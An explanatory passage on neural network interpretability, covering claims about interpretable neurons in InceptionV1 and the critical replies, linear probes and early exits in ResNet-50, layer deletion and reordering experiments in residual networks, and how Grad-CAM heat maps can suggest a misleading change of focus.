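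Cammarata blames the confusing late layers largely on InceptionV1's architecture, and adds that weak tools made the problem worse. Almost none of the neurons in that network's last layer were easy to interpret at first. He then trained a network of the same size, on the same amount of data, with architectural improvements that other researchers had developed to help deep layers learn. In its last layer, 99–100% of the neurons were easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. A neuron that covered many kinds of car in the smaller versions might split into detectors for particular kinds in the larger ones.

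His team also tried to force superposition, as 高 reports, by cutting layer 3b of InceptionV1 from 480 channels to 10 and retraining the network from scratch. InceptionV1 has no skip connection around this layer, so all the information had to pass through the ten channels. Each channel was still interpretable but covered more. One, for example, covered the orientations of ten earlier curve detectors. If networks pack unrelated features together when they run out of room, the channels should have mixed such features instead.

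If these results hold up, researchers could trace how the network builds objects from parts all the way to the last layer. But the 99–100% figure is the share of neurons that are easy to interpret, as the dog channels seemed to be in 2020, and doesn't guarantee that the interpretations are right.

The replies have been mixed. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report, quotes several critics. Chris Potts of Stanford University said the essay was little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models.

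Most of the follow-up work concerns language models. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the essay's technical companion, report that individual neurons in these models can be described concisely and that few matter at a time. A critical reply by inneratom-ai (2026), *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons each of 23 models needed per token (a word or piece of a word) to keep its predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. A circuit could therefore be harder to trace in a larger model even if each neuron is easy to understand. These measurements don't test the claims about InceptionV1.

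### When the answer becomes readable

Circuits show how features are built, but not how close a layer is to the final answer. Researchers have measured this since the 2010s with linear probes. A probe is a simple classifier that they train on the responses of one layer while leaving the network itself unchanged. If $h_k$ stands for the responses of layer $k$, the probe's predicted probabilities are

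$$p_k = \mathrm{softmax}(W_k h_k + b_k),$$

where training sets only the weights $W_k$ and the constants $b_k$. A probe can do little more than add up evidence, so it succeeds only if the layer has already arranged the information in a convenient form.

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, trained probes on a ResNet-50 ImageNet classifier. They averaged each channel over all positions before giving it to the probe. The network has 16 residual blocks in four groups, and the number of channels doubles from one group to the next. The table gives the percentage of validation images the probes misclassified.

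| Blocks | Channels | Error after first block of group (%) | Error after last block of group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 256 | 94 | 88 |
| 4–7 | 512 | 87 | 76 |
| 8–13 | 1,024 | 77 | 51 |
| 14–16 | 2,048 | 41 | 31 |

A probe on the raw pixels was wrong 99% of the time. The error then fell at almost every block, and there was no single block where the network suddenly recognised the object. Later probes had more channels, which could have made classification easier, but 53 of the 63 percentage points of improvement between blocks 1 and 16 came within groups of blocks that had the same number of channels.

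Probe error can fall across layers even without training. In a small network for handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio found that it fell from 8% to 2% across layers with random weights, and the first ReLU made the biggest difference. Digits are much easier to classify than ImageNet photographs, so random layers probably explain less of the ResNet-50 result. An untrained ResNet-50 would be the right comparison.

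A falling error doesn't mean that later layers find new evidence in the image. In a network whose layers form a chain, each layer can use only what the previous one passes on. If $T$ is the true class, the information about it can't increase:

$$I(T; h_{k+1}) \le I(T; h_k).$$

Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference with a photograph of a lion stored as a page of computer code. The code contains everything in the picture, but a person couldn't recognize the lion from it in time to escape. Later layers similarly make the class easier to read. A poor result from a linear probe is therefore weak evidence that a layer lacks information, as is a cold region on a heat map.

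A good probe result is also limited, because the probe is a separate classifier. It shows that someone could read the answer from block 13 about half the time, but only ablation could show that the rest of the network uses the same information in the same way.

Early exits make a similar readout part of the network. Designers attach extra classifiers to some of the middle layers and train them along with the rest of the network. If a classifier's confidence is above a chosen threshold, the network outputs that classifier's answer and stops, so the later layers can't have contributed. This is more direct evidence than a probe provides, since the early answer is the network's actual output.

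But training an exit rewards the early layers for making the class readable sooner, so the exit an image takes doesn't show how early an ordinary network could have classified it. Images can also leave at different points. A plain photograph of a car might take an early exit, while a crowded street goes through to the end. If so, a given layer isn't the same step of the decision for every image.

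Probes and early exits can show that an answer becomes readable gradually, but not that the network processes regions in a particular order. The ResNet-50 experiment averaged over positions before applying the probes, which removed the location of the evidence. A probe at each position, trained to recognise the whole tumour, the core and the enhancing part separately, would test the brain tumour claim more directly. If the whole tumour became readable several layers before the core, that would support a coarse-to-fine order in what can be read from the layers. Researchers would still need to show that the later result depends on the earlier one.

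### Deleting and reordering layers

If each layer carried out a necessary step, removing one should disrupt every layer after it. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) tested this in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, using two networks trained to sort CIFAR-10 images into ten classes. These were a 15-layer VGG network, which has a single path from input to output, and a 110-layer ResNet made of 54 residual blocks. After training, they deleted one layer or block at a time without retraining the network.

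Deleting any layer of the VGG network reduced its accuracy to chance, while deleting a block of the ResNet usually made no noticeable difference. The exceptions were the blocks that shrink the grid, and deleting those had only a modest effect. A 200-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet gave similar results.

The reason is the skip connection around each block. If $y_{i-1}$ is the input to block $i$ and $f_i$ stands for its convolutions, its output is

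$$y_i = y_{i-1} + f_i(y_{i-1}).$$

Deleting the block removes $f_i$ but still passes on $y_{i-1}$. For two blocks, the formula becomes

$$y_2 = y_0 + f_1(y_0) + f_2\big(y_0 + f_1(y_0)\big).$$

With two blocks, the signal can go through both, either one or neither, which makes four paths. With 54 blocks there are $2^{54}$ paths, and more than 95% of them go through between 19 and 35 blocks. A response at block 40 therefore combines signals that have passed through different numbers of blocks, and is not simply the result of 40 steps in a row. The paths aren't fully separate calculations, however, because the second block receives a sum and processes it as a whole.

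Veit and colleagues then deleted several blocks at random, and the error rose smoothly as they deleted more. With ten blocks gone, only one path in 1,024 remained, but the network still got about 80% of the images right. When they swapped random pairs of blocks, the error also rose smoothly with the amount of reordering. The network therefore tolerated some reordering, though it worked best in the order it had learned.

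The swaps involved only blocks with compatible dimensions and left out those that shrink the grid. A block working on a fine grid could not change places with one working on a coarse grid, so the broad order from fine to coarse remained. The experiment therefore does not show that order hardly matters in a ResNet. It is compatible with a network that builds objects from parts over many blocks, each making a small revision, but it counts against treating every block as a separate step.

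A layer can be necessary only because the next layer depends on the format of its output, so the VGG result does not show on its own that every layer contributes to recognition. Suppose one layer only swapped the wheel and window channels, and the next layer was trained on them in that order. Deleting the swapping layer would ruin the car detector, even though that layer had added nothing to the recognition of cars.

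Recent work on language models, which also have skip connections, is consistent with the reordering test. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, moved the outputs of individual neurons to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. If a ResNet's blocks share a format in this way, that would help explain why the network tolerates some reordering.

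This complicates the brain tumour study, because the DenseUnet and ResUnet, whose heat maps narrowed most clearly, both have connections that bypass some of their layers. If the ResNet results also apply to these two networks, their layers were the least likely in the study to be steps.

### How building a car can look like a change of focus

The simplified car detector shows how combining parts can narrow the heat map even if the network doesn't examine regions in any order. A street photograph might contain one car and two bicycles. The car has two windows, each above a wheel, and the bicycles have four wheels in total. The earlier layer responds with 1 at each window and wheel, so four of its eight responses lie on the car. The later layer responds only at the two places where a window is above a wheel, both on the car. The score for "car" is the sum of those later responses.

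| Map | Heat on the car, earlier layer (%) | Heat on the car, later layer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Activation map | 50 | 100 |
| Grad-CAM | 50 | 100 |
| Gradient times activation | 100 | 100 |

The activation map narrows because the later layer is more selective, a real effect of combining parts. Grad-CAM's map also narrows, but because its averaging puts heat on the bicycles' wheels in the earlier layer. Gradient times activation gives those wheels no heat, since a wheel with no window above it produces too weak a signal to activate the car detector.

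The bicycles never added anything to the score for "car", but someone who saw only the Grad-CAM maps might say that the network first considered the whole street and then settled on the car.
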